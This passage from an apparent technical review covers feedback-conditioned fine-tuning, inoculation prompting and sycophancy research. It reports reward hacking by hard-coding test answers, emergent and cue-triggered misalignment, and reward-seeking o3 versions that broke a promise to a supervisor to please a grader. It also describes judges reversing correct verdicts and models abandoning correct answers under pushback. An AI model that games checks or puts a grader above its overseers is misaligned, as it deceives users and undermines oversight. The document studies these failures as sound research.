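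The same ability is a hazard, which training has preserved and strengthened. The base model got 36 percent of the problems wrong, and the FCP gets 83 percent wrong on request. A developer can put praise before every request and remove the special markers from anything a user types. But the model also reads documents, earlier messages and the output of tools, which may contain criticism in ordinary words, and the experiment doesn't show whether criticism outside the markers has the same effect. In mathematics the worst result is a wrong answer, but a coding model would have learned to write insecure code on request if its critic had written "leaves the database open to attack" above enough examples.

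### Averaging out the condition

Suppose that a model has learned the conditional distribution perfectly and that we average its behaviour over all critiques, weighting each one by how often the critic writes it about answers to this request. Bayes' rule gives

$$\sum_c p(c \mid x)\, p(o \mid x, c) = \sum_c p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)\, p(c \mid x, o) = p_{\text{ref}}(o \mid x)$$

The last step holds because the probabilities of all possible critiques of an answer add up to 1. Averaging out the condition gives back the reference model.

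The earlier example with answers A, B and C shows why. Of the reference model's 1,000 answers, 300 received the praise and 700 received some other critique. Those 700 were 540 As, 150 Bs and 10 Cs.

| Condition | Share of the data | A | B | C | Expected chance of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The praise | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Any other critique | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
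| Average | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

Conditioning sorts the reference model's answers into groups without changing the total. Whatever the model gains after praise, it loses after other critiques.

The offline data of Luo and colleagues contain one right and one wrong answer to each problem, so a model that learned the data perfectly would average 50 percent on every training problem. That is better than the reference model does on a problem it solves one time in eight, but worse than it does on a problem it solves seven times in eight.

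Online rounds change the average in a more useful way because the model generates the new answers while conditioned on praise. Averaging over the fresh critiques of those answers recovers the distribution that produced them, which is the previous round's behaviour under praise. Conditioning may therefore still produce a lasting improvement, but the improvement has to come from better outputs entering the data rather than from labelling a fixed set of outputs.

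### A request with no condition

A real network does not compute this average when the condition is missing. Luo and colleagues' training data always have a critique between the two markers, so a request without one is an unfamiliar kind of input after training. The model may respond much as it did before fine-tuning, because the training examples looked different from such a request. It may also imitate whatever was most common in those examples, because the same weights handle both cases. Luo and colleagues put praise before every benchmark question, so their results don't show which of these happens.

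One proposal for future work is to use an empty pair of markers as a neutral condition. The model would learn what the empty markers mean from the examples that carry them. If the trainer deletes the critiques from a random tenth of the data, the model learns to produce average outputs when it sees no critique, which is the reference model's behaviour. If the trainer deletes critiques only from correct answers, the model learns to answer correctly when it sees no critique. For requests without a critique, this second version would be rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but with the bad outputs still in the data alongside their critiques. It would work only if the model kept the examples with empty markers separate from those with critiques.

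### Good and bad tokens in pretraining

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) used conditions from the start of training. They trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens of web text or Python code. Software split each document into sentences or lines, scored each one, and put a "good" or "bad" token in front of it. Tagging each sentence worked much better than tagging whole documents.

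| Goal | Score | Requirement for the "good" token |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid offensive text | a classifier's estimate of the probability that the sentence is toxic | at most about 0.00056 |
| Avoid personal information | names, addresses, phone numbers and similar items per character | none found |
| Follow PEP8, the Python style guide | violations per character | none found |

In the doctoral thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences*, Korbak (2024) points out that this method approximates the distribution of internet text given the "good" token. Feedback-conditioned fine-tuning applies the same reweighting to the reference model's outputs instead of internet text.

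The FCP's training leaves the critique out of the loss, but Korbak and colleagues included the "good" and "bad" tokens in it, so their model also learned to write them. It could produce a "bad" token halfway through a text and continue with text to match. To prevent this, they started each text with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero. For web text, they also blocked any further "good" tokens. For Python, they let the model write a "good" token before each new line and deleted these tokens afterwards.

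Blocking both tokens leaves every sentence after the first without its own tag. Even so, the average toxicity score on the offensive-text task was 0.0011 after conditional pretraining, compared with 0.0141 after ordinary pretraining. The effect of one token can therefore last through several untagged sentences, although the samples were at most 128 tokens long and the opening token remained in the model's context throughout.

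Korbak and colleagues compared conditional pretraining with four other ways of using the same scores, including filtering, which discards the worst documents. Filtering followed the Python style guide better, but it reduced general ability more than any other method on both the Python and the personal-information tasks. Conditional pretraining gave the best compromise overall. On web text, its models were slightly better than ordinary ones at predicting the last word of a passage and about as good on standard language tests after fine-tuning, but conditional pretraining made models worse at writing working programs.

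Introducing feedback early in training also helped. On the personal-information task, conditional pretraining ended with a score of 0.0013. Models that had ordinary pretraining first scored 0.0018 when the feedback covered the second half of the training data and 0.0023 when it covered only the last tenth. This is partly because a pretrained model has not been trained on the new tokens, and introducing them made the models noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens of fine-tuning. Critiques in ordinary words should cause less disruption, but they are still introduced after the model has learned its existing behavior.

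Korbak and colleagues also had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to provoke bad text. Over ten rounds, they gave it the most successful earlier prompts as examples. After the last round, the conditional models' scores for offensive text and personal information were up to ten times lower than those of ordinary models. The scores were still rising, so a more persistent attacker would have done better. The attacker also could not control the condition, because the software put the "good" token before each attack and blocked the "bad" token in the reply. This is a fair test for a company that runs the model on its own servers, but anyone who downloads the weights can begin with the "bad" token.

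Tagging every sentence with a token slightly worsened one of Korbak and colleagues' measures of general ability, the KL divergence from GPT-3, a much larger model. They conjecture that GPT-3's text, which has no tokens, is unfamiliar to a model that has seen a token before every sentence. They therefore left a random 1 percent of sentences untagged, which slightly improved the measure and had a negligible effect on how much bad text the model wrote. By the averaging argument, though, a random sample of untagged sentences teaches the model that no tag means ordinary internet text, including insults and phone numbers. The untagged sentences would have to be good ones to make untagged prompts safe.

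More recently, Cui and colleagues used critiques of documents as conditions in pretraining, and Castillo and colleagues used 844 features. Other researchers have instead labelled only the bad examples.

### Asking for bad behaviour during training

In October 2025, two groups published the same method, which both called inoculation prompting. It adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts and removes the request at test time. The model then shows the behaviour less often than if it had been trained without the request.

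Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. Without an added instruction, the model learned both habits and applied them to unrelated prompts. When each training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, though often still in capitals. In another experiment, half of the answers were in Spanish and half in French, and only the Spanish examples included the instruction. The trained model reliably answered ordinary prompts in French. This is close to the second use of empty markers above, because the model associated prompts without the instruction with the training examples that had lacked it.

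In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested the method on cheating in code. They trained Qwen2-7B only on programs that pass the one visible test by hard-coding its answer, paired with instructions such as "Your code should only work on the provided test case". With two of the four instructions they tried, the model then solved more problems without cheating than it had before training. They think this is because it had still learned to follow instructions and write valid Python. Unrelated instructions, such as a ban on C#, helped much less, so the benefit does not come merely from using different prompts in training and testing.

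Tan and colleagues suggest that the request works by making the bad output less surprising. This could work because cross-entropy loss pushes less on tokens the model already expects. The model computes each token's probability, $p$, from a score, and the loss pushes up the score of each token in the training text with a force proportional to $1 - p$. If a token that begins a cheat has a probability of 0.1 after an ordinary prompt and 0.9 after a request to cheat, the push is nine times as strong after the ordinary prompt. The request leaves less for the model to learn, so training changes the shared weights less.

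Several results fit this account. Tan and colleagues found that a prompt had to describe the behaviour to work, and that a similar prompt without the description did nothing. They also taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, after which the prompt "You are Bob" inoculated it against Spanish. A parallel experiment with a character called Alice, who writes in capitals, had a weaker effect. Before training, Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each instruction brought out the bad behaviour, and this predicted how well the instruction worked in four of five cases, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90.

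The fifth case was the Qwen2 model trained on code that cheats. None of the instructions made it cheat before training, yet some of them worked well. Wichers and colleagues explain that this base model had not learned to follow instructions, which accounts for why the prediction failed but not why some instructions worked. Perhaps the model connected the instruction with the cheating early in training, and the instruction then reduced the pressure as usual.

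Feedback-conditioned fine-tuning also puts a complaint in front of each poor answer, so it may likewise keep those answers from worsening the model's responses to bare requests. There are two reasons not to expect more. First, inoculation limits the spread of a behaviour that the training data would otherwise introduce, but the poor answers here come from the reference model, which will keep producing them. Second, critiques may be weak inoculations at first. The instruct model in Luo and colleagues' test was as accurate when given the complaint as when given praise, which suggests that an ordinary model does not treat a critique as a request for the faults it describes.

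(A related method in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses labels that describe the evaluation, so that the model can still learn something from weak feedback.)

### When the behaviour comes back

An inoculated model can still produce the bad behaviour when prompted to. Inoculation made this more likely in two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues tested. One of the two, Qwen2.5-7B, cheated more often when told to cheat than a model trained on the same data without inoculation, and also became more willing to follow other harmful instructions. Preliminary runs in two settings suggested that the protection weakens as training continues.

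Harmless prompts can have the same effect. Much of the evidence concerns emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, also behaves badly on unrelated topics, for example by praising Nazis. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write secure code" could trigger this behavior in a model they had inoculated against it.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied the problem more systematically. They first tested models trained on a mixture of good and bad data without inoculation. In one experiment, 20 percent of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o then gave no misaligned answers to a user who was bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing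 trip. In another experiment, they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90 percent of the examples were insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 percent of the time. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25.0 percent.

These models had learned a condition that nobody wrote down, and a feedback-conditioned model could do the same. If most of the poor answers in its data concern one programming language, the model can reduce its loss by using that language, as well as the critique, as a sign of a poor answer.

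Later training on good examples does not necessarily solve the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved when the prompt contained cues related to code. Conditional training could similarly finish with good examples that have no tags. This would probably improve the answers to untagged requests, but it might leave the behaviour under the "bad" tag almost unchanged, and the developer would miss this unless the tests included the tag.

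Inoculated models had the same weakness. The inoculation prompt brought the bad behaviour back, as did harmless prompts of a similar form and even prompts with the opposite meaning. The effect was smaller, but did not disappear, when the training outputs came from the model itself or included written reasoning. Since feedback-conditioned fine-tuning uses the model's own outputs, the effect should be smaller there too.

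Feedback-conditioned fine-tuning also has the advantage that its data contain praise as well as complaints. Training with only one kind of instruction does not push a model to learn exactly what distinguishes that instruction from others. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) addresses this by giving the clean examples a variety of prompts, including neutral ones, unrelated statements, requests for the opposite behaviour and direct negations of the inoculation prompt. The paper reports that fewer prompts then bring back the bad behaviour. Feedback-conditioned data have this contrast from the start, because "clear and complete" and "unclear and incomplete" appear above different answers. The gap between 68.5 and 17.1 percent shows that the FCP learned to tell clear praise from a clear complaint, but none of Luo and colleagues' four conditions included a negation, such as "not at all incoherent".

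Prompts can also trigger a learned condition without using its exact wording. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) adds a new "quarantine" token to training prompts in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. All three test prompts that contained the token raised the rate of misaligned behaviour. Prompts that negated the token or replaced it with English synonyms often did too, although the strength of this effect varied widely between training runs. Blocking a single token, as Korbak and colleagues did, would not prevent a synonym from having this effect.

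Prompts that bring back the suppressed behaviour are hard to identify by reading them. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compares the model's internal activity under different prompts. The closer this activity is to its state under the inoculation prompt, the more of the suppressed behaviour returns. This measure predicts the effect better than comparing the prompts' text, and a developer could use it to search for risky prompts before release. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) proposes replacing inoculation prompts with adapters, which are small sets of additional weights, and reports fewer surprising triggers. It also notes that requests for seriously harmful behaviour often fail to bring it out before training, perhaps because the model refuses them. By Tan and colleagues' account, such requests should work poorly as inoculation prompts.

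### Reinforcement learning after conditioning

Developers rarely use only one kind of training. Korbak describes alignment methods as layers, with each stage starting from the model the previous stage produced. A developer might therefore hope that reinforcement learning would correct any problems that remain after conditioning.

In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) used supervised fine-tuning to train Gemma 3 1B on two sets of answers to the same multiple-choice science questions. Each question appeared once after the words "Distribution: A" and once after "Distribution: B". In the first set, the answers began with "I am Alice", were correct after A and refused to answer after B. In the second, they began with "I am Bob", refused after A and were correct after B. The trained model answered as Alice and as Bob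 about half the time each, whichever label the question followed.

They then ran reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers. Accuracy after A rose from 40 to 63 percent, and accuracy after B fell from 40 percent to zero. Training on B instead had the opposite effect. The questions were the same after both labels, and the original Gemma model answered 65 percent of them correctly, so the trained model could still answer them. It had learned to act as Alice, who refuses to answer after B.

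A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose that the model chooses behaviour $i$ with probability $w_i$, where the $w_i$ are computed from adjustable scores $\eta_i$ by the usual softmax function, and that behaviour $i$ earns an average reward of $r_i$ on the training questions. The expected reward is $J = \sum_i w_i r_i$, and its gradient is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = w_i\,(r_i - J)$$

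Training raises the score of any behaviour that does better than average and lowers the others. If Alice and Bob are equally likely, and after A Alice earns 0.6 and Bob earns 0, then $J$ is 0.3 and the gradients for their scores are +0.15 for Alice and −0.15 for Bob. Alice's probability therefore rises towards 1. Only Bob answers questions after B, so accuracy there is 0.6 times his probability, and it falls from 0.3 towards zero. Behaviour after B doesn't enter the calculation, because no training question carries that label.

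The effect also occurs with more than two behaviours. Barzdukas and colleagues used six labels to create 20 behaviours, each of which answers after three of the labels and refuses after the other three. Reinforcement learning on labels A, D and F raised accuracy after those labels to about 60 percent and reduced it to zero after B, C and E. In another version, the labels were years. Training on questions labelled 2025, and then on questions labelled 2026, raised accuracy for each year in turn, but accuracy for 2027 stayed at zero throughout. The two-behaviour result also held for other models, up to Gemma 3 27B, and when two different question sets replaced the artificial labels.

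All of these models are deliberately artificial. Their training data tied competence after one label to refusal after another, so reinforcement learning could not select one without the other. Luo and colleagues' data contain no such link. An answer's quality is tied to its own critique, and nothing in the data requires a model that answers well after praise to answer badly after a complaint or on a bare request. We should therefore not expect a feedback-conditioned model to collapse to zero.

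The experiment shows that a higher reward under one condition is no evidence of improvement under another. If a developer continues to put praise before every prompt during reinforcement learning, no reward depends on what the model writes after a complaint or without a condition. The behaviour after a complaint may improve because the weights are shared, or it may not change. In Dubiński and colleagues' models, bad behaviour persisted after training on 10,000 good examples that lacked the relevant cue. Reinforcement learning on prompts without a condition, or self-distillation from the praised behaviour, would at least improve the case that most users will encounter, but neither directly trains the model to answer well after a complaint.

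To stop complaints from leading to poor answers, the trainer would have to put complaints in front of requests and reward good answers. Enough of this training would teach the model to ignore critiques, so the developer could no longer use them to control the quality of its answers. A developer who always wants the model's best answer could accept that loss. A developer who wants to keep the control has to keep the poor answers too, and to test the model with praise, complaints, paraphrases, negations and no condition at all, before and after every later stage of training.

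## When the critics themselves are wrong

Putting praise before a request gets good answers only if the critic praised good answers during training. The formula for what a model writes after praise includes the probability that the critic praises each answer, but no term for the answer's actual quality. The model can learn the difference between "write something good" and "write something this critic would praise" only from examples where the critic's praise doesn't match the answer's quality and the critiques reveal the mismatch.

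Luo and colleagues write that their method requires only that feedback be "non-deceptive". An honest critic who is often mistaken would meet this requirement, and the model would learn that critic's mistakes too.

### How praise can spread confident mistakes

Suppose a model answers difficult medical questions, and a critic calls an answer "clear and convincing" whenever it sounds authoritative. The model's correct answers usually include a caveat, and 40 percent of them get this comment, compared with 80 percent of its confident wrong answers and 10 percent of its admissions that it doesn't know. The table shows, in percent, what happens if the model conditions perfectly on the comment in repeated online rounds.

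| | Correct, with a caveat | Confident and wrong | "I don't know" | Chance of praise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50 | 20 | 30 | 39 |
| After 1 round | 51 | 41 | 8 | 54 |
| After 2 rounds | 38 | 61 | 1 | 64 |
| After 3 rounds | 24 | 76 | 0 | 70 |

The first round doubles the share of confident wrong answers, which mostly replace "I don't know". A trainer who looked only at the share of correct answers would see a small improvement. By the third round, three quarters of the answers are confidently wrong, and the critic's feedback is more favorable than ever.

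Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a general condition for this kind of change. Their result concerns reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but it also applies to a round of conditioning on praise, for which the ideal solution has the same form. If a fraction $p$ of the reference model's answers have some fault, one round changes that fraction by

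$$\frac{p\,(1-p)\,(m_1 - m_0)}{\bar{s}}$$

where $m_1$ is the average chance of praise for answers with the fault, $m_0$ the average for answers without it, and $\bar{s}$ the overall average. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.8 × (0.80 − 0.29) / 0.39, or 0.21. A fault therefore spreads whenever the answers that have it draw more praise than the rest, even if the critic judges most other things well. It can't spread if the reference model never commits it.

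Correct answers can gain slightly in the first round of training and then lose ground, because repeated rounds increasingly favour whichever answers are most likely to be praised. Shapira and colleagues point out that stronger optimisation can cause this kind of reversal.

Reference models are usually already sycophantic, meaning that they tend to agree with a user's false belief. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after each training stage of three open models. After supervised fine-tuning, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92 percent of what they were after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. This doesn't contradict the formula, which only gives the condition for an increase in sycophancy, but it suggests that a trainer should measure sycophancy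 in the reference model before blaming the critic.

Written critiques help only with the faults a critic notices. If the critic also believes the user's false claim, the critic will label both true and false answers "correct", and the written critique will carry no more information than a score would.

Giving the critic tools doesn't fully prevent wrong verdicts. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) studies AI judges that can run code and inspect an agent's work. A casual, hedged remark that the agent might not have finished reversed about one in ten of a judge's correct verdicts. In 75 percent of Claude Opus 4.6's harmful reversals, the judge investigated, stated the right conclusion in its own words and then overrode it to agree with the hint. These hints came from whoever asked for the verdict. If a phrase in the answer itself, such as "I have verified every step", had a similar effect, conditioning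 on praise would make the model use that phrase more often.

### Does conditioning avoid reward hacking?

Luo and colleagues argue that their FCP avoids reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting the judge's errors without doing the task better. GPT-5-nano's scores for both models rose sharply at first, but the GRPO model, which was trained directly on those scores, then scored higher than the FCP. Because the FCP was just as accurate, Luo and colleagues conclude that written feedback is a more robust training signal.

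The result shows that the FCP reached that accuracy without such high scores, but not that GRPO was hacking. GRPO may have earned its extra points through clarity or rigour, which count towards the scores but not the benchmarks. The usual sign of hacking is a score that keeps rising while real performance falls, but GRPO was about as accurate as the FCP. And because the critic could see the reference answers, neither model could easily get a wrong answer scored as correct.

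A simpler explanation is that the FCP optimised less for the judge's score. GRPO pushes towards the highest available score, while conditioning on praise produces a typical praised answer. An earlier GRPO checkpoint, or a GRPO run with a strong KL penalty, would probably also have scored lower, but that wouldn't make either method immune to reward hacking. Repeated rounds of conditioning act like a weakening KL penalty, so they should eventually exploit the critic's errors too. The run in which praise for concision kept shortening the answers may be an early example.

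An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving the critic a weakness. The experimenters would hide the reference answers from it and instruct it to praise any solution that claims to have been checked. They would then train an FCP and several GRPO models with different KL penalties, continue well past the point where accuracy peaks, and save many checkpoints of each. Finally, they would compare checkpoints that received the same score from the critic. If the FCP's checkpoints are more accurate and contain fewer empty claims of checking, conditioning is more robust. If they fall on the same curve as GRPO's, the FCP had only stopped earlier on that curve.

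### Asking for a better evaluator

If critics can't avoid making mistakes, a trainer might tell the model what kind of mistakes to expect. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues label each training example with a description of its evaluator. At test time, the label describes a better evaluator than any in training. This method conditions the model on the source of the judgement, whereas feedback-conditioned fine-tuning conditions it on the judgement itself.

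Their first experiment concerns political bias. They wrote 3,240 pairs of prompts, each with a progressive and a conservative version, and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer them in the style of four editors, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The progressive editors' answers made a strong case for progressive positions and a weak one for conservative positions, and the conservative editors' answers did the reverse. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on these answers in three ways: with no label, with a label describing the editor whose style the answer used, and with the labels shuffled. The test label, which never appeared in training, described an unbiased evaluator who treats all perspectives with equal rigour. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the model treated both sides of 1,350 new pairs equally well.

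| Model | Even-handed pairs (%) | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Not fine-tuned | 82.0 | 8.7 |
| Fine-tuned without labels | 49.8 | 3.8 |
| Fine-tuned with shuffled labels | 49.4 | 3.5 |
| Fine-tuned with correct labels | 64.8 | 0.5 |

The shuffled labels test whether extra text in the prompt is enough to help. It isn't, so the 15-point gain depends on matching each label to the right answers. But a model trained on random labels also learns that labels mean nothing, so we would expect it to ignore the word "unbiased" as well.

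Correct labels undid a little under half of the damage caused by the biased data. The original model, given the same unbiased label, was still much more even-handed, although it refused more often. Labelling is therefore useful only when a developer needs something else from the biased data, since skipping the training would have produced a more balanced model.

One Claude model wrote the training answers and another judged the results, with no human raters. Harris and colleagues call the results directional because a judge may favour text from a related model. This is less of a problem when comparing the three fine-tuned models, since they all learned from the same Claude answers.

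It is also unclear whether the model extrapolated. An unbiased editor falls between a progressive and a conservative one, so the model may have interpolated. Or the labels may have worked like inoculation prompts, tying the bias to the four familiar editors and leaving the original behaviour partly intact under any unfamiliar label. Testing the model with an irrelevant new label, such as an evaluator who cares about spelling, would show whether the word "unbiased" mattered.

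### Rewarding agreement with wrong sums

The second experiment uses PPO and has a clearer scale. A user adds two one-digit numbers and asks whether the answer is right. Half of the answers are wrong. The reward depends on the evaluator's suggestibility, $s$, which varies evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 in training:

| User's answer | Reward for "You are correct" | Reward for "You are incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
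| Right | 1 or $s$, whichever is larger | 0 |
| Wrong | $s$ | 1 |

The label gives $s$ as a percentage of its maximum, so the training labels range from 33 to 100 percent. The test label is 0 percent, which corresponds to an evaluator who gives no credit for agreeing with a wrong answer.

Over nine runs, models trained without labels averaged 47.9 percent wrongful agreement and 51.5 percent accuracy. With shuffled labels the figures were 47.6 and 48.4 percent, and with correct labels they were 21.6 and 73.8 percent. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had 47.4 percent wrongful agreement and 52.6 percent accuracy. These add up to 100, so wrongful agreement appears to be a share of all the questions, which can't go much above 50 percent. The original model therefore accepted nearly every wrong sum, and the models trained with correct labels still accepted roughly four in ten.

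Six of the nine labelled runs in that average learned to follow the label, while the other three stayed about as sycophantic as the original model. The average and the spread imply that the successful runs had a wrongful agreement rate of roughly 10 percent. A method that fails in a third of its runs could still be useful if the trainer can identify the failures, but that requires some questions with trusted answers.

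The model trained without labels kept accepting wrong sums whatever label it received at test time, so adding the label at that point was not enough by itself. But this model was a weak baseline, and the reward table shows why. Without a label, it had no information about $s$, which averages 1. Accepting a wrong sum therefore earned an average reward of 1, the same as rejecting it, so the model ended training almost where it started.

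With the label, honesty scores higher than wrongful agreement whenever $s$ is below 1, which is half of the training range. The model had to learn to reject wrong sums at labels below 67 percent and continue to do so below 33 percent. Some evaluators in training already preferred this kind of behaviour, so the model didn't have to discover it. Harris and colleagues also chose which version of each model to keep by testing it at a label of 17 percent, which was outside the training range, so the test at 0 percent was not entirely independent.

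A comparison with filtering would be useful but is missing. Anyone who knows how suggestible each evaluator is can discard the examples from the most suggestible ones and train on the rest without labels. Here, keeping only the evaluators with $s$ below 1 would reward honesty directly. To be worth using, labelling would need to outperform filtering or work when *every* available evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour.

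### Truth or a guess at the verdict

Suppose that every code reviewer in the training data overlooks the same security hole. Labels rate the reviewers from "misses most flaws" to "misses few flaws", and at test time the developer asks for code that would satisfy a reviewer who misses nothing. One model applies everything it has learned about security and writes code without the hole. Another writes code that the training reviewers would have considered flawless, with careful comments and thorough tests, but it still contains the hole. Both models fit the training data equally well.

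The same ambiguity appears in work on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when nobody can check. The model's answers might come from a "direct translator", which reports what the model internally represents as true, or a "human simulator", which reports what a human judge would conclude from the limited evidence available. Evaluation-conditioned training needs something like the direct translator, since only the model's own knowledge can supply what the evaluators lacked.

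Harris and colleagues give some reasons for hope. Earlier research found that models can partly predict whether their own answers are correct, and that their internal activity can indicate whether a statement is true even when the text is misleading. Neural networks also tend to learn simple patterns first, and the pattern that better reviewers find more real flaws might be simpler than a detailed model of each reviewer's blind spots. Strong models trained on a weaker model's labels have also corrected some of its errors.

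But this argument works best for scattered errors. Harris and colleagues acknowledge that systematic errors are harder to correct, because a rule like "agree with the user" is also simple and explains much of the feedback. The evidence about internal activity shows that the model may contain the relevant knowledge, but not whether a label would make the model use it.

They also consider the objection that a model might use the label only to identify a real evaluator. "Suggestibility 50%" would then mean "the evaluator from those training examples", and a description of a perfect evaluator might have little effect because it matches nobody. They expect even hypothetical labels to influence the model to some extent, since it is usually uncertain about how its output will be evaluated, but say the question needs more attention.

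Neither experiment can show whether the model draws on its own knowledge or only imitates a better critic. In the addition task, the reward was calculated from the true sum, so the training data showed the model when agreement and truth differed. A better test would use problems that the model solves when asked plainly but that all the training critics get wrong in the same way. Each critique would be labeled with the critic's general reliability, and the model would then be asked for an answer that would satisfy a critic who is never mistaken. If it gave the same answer as when asked plainly, the label would have drawn on what the model knows. If it repeated the critics' shared error, it would only have learned to imitate a more impressive critic. The same test would work for feedback-conditioned fine-tuning, with "correct, according to a perfect reviewer" as the target feedback.

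### Models that side with their grader

There is evidence that some models distinguish what a grader rewards from what anyone else wants, and choose the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from several points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one set, the grader rewarded one thing and the developer or user wanted the opposite, and the other set reversed these preferences. The difference between the copies' behaviour shows which party the model follows.

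If the documents had described only the grader's preference, and not the users' opposing one, a model that followed it might have treated it as the users' preference too.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes a test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87 percent of the time when the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and 9 percent of the time when the documents swapped the two. For an early version, the rates were 40 and 24 percent. The tendency to favor what the grader rewarded over what leadership wanted also grew on neutral matters of coding style, although the increase was small or uncertain on some types of task.

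Højmark and colleagues checked the method by training models to please a known party. The method usually identified that party, but a model trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader in three of four settings.

The 9 percent figure suggests that even a model that cares mainly about its grader can behave honestly if it believes the grader rewards honesty, so a label describing a better evaluator could work. However, the good behaviour would last only as long as the belief. Højmark and colleagues put their claims in training documents because they expected a capable model to disbelieve such claims in a prompt, or to recognise them as a test. A label describing a perfect evaluator is this kind of claim, and it is usually false.

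Nobody seems to have run this test on a feedback-conditioned model. The o3 versions learned from rewards without critiques in their prompts, so the result may not carry over. But feedback-conditioned fine-tuning explicitly trains a model to work out which outputs a critic would describe in a given way. Comparing an FCP with a GRPO model from the same starting point would show whether this training makes a model more or less inclined to side with the critic.

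### Obeying a mistaken critique

Critics can also be wrong after training, when a user or another model comments on a first answer and asks for a revision. Tayal and colleagues warn that a model trained with critiques in its context may learn to follow them whether or not they are right. Their evidence comes from research on sycophancy in general, and the experiments below also concern models trained in other ways.

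*Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answer was wrong, whether or not it was. At three stages of training, the model abandoned 22 to 32 percent of its correct answers and corrected only about 6 percent of its wrong ones. Compared with a neutral request to review the answer, telling the model it was wrong lowered accuracy by 3 to 4 points at the first stage and about 9 points after preference training. The model treated the message more as an instruction to change its answer than as evidence that the answer was wrong.

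At the first stage, the model lost 31.0 percent of its right answers and rescued 6.3 percent of its wrong ones. If half of its answers are right, complaints do more good than harm only if the critic objects to wrong answers about five times as often as to right ones. This assumes that the complaints don't explain the error. Complaints that did should rescue more answers.

The harm also depends on how much the model can write before it answers again. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) finds that an uninformative challenge can prompt a model to correct itself when it has room to reason, but that the model is more likely to give in when its reply must be short. Disagreement alone may therefore be useful if it makes the model check its work.

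The choice of training examples could make a model more likely to follow mistaken critiques. In both Imitation learning from Language Feedback and Song and colleagues' two-turn training, a request for revision almost always meant that something was wrong, so training did little to teach the model to question one. Such a model would probably do badly when a user objects to a correct answer.

The obvious remedy is to include mistaken critiques in the training data and reward the model for keeping a correct answer. *ReCrit* (2026) takes a related approach in scientific reasoning. It checks whether each answer was right before and after the critic's comment, trains on that change, and counts a change from right to wrong as sycophancy. But a model could keep every correct answer by ignoring all criticism, and models often fail to absorb good feedback as it is. Training therefore needs both correct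 and mistaken critiques, and a way to tell them apart.
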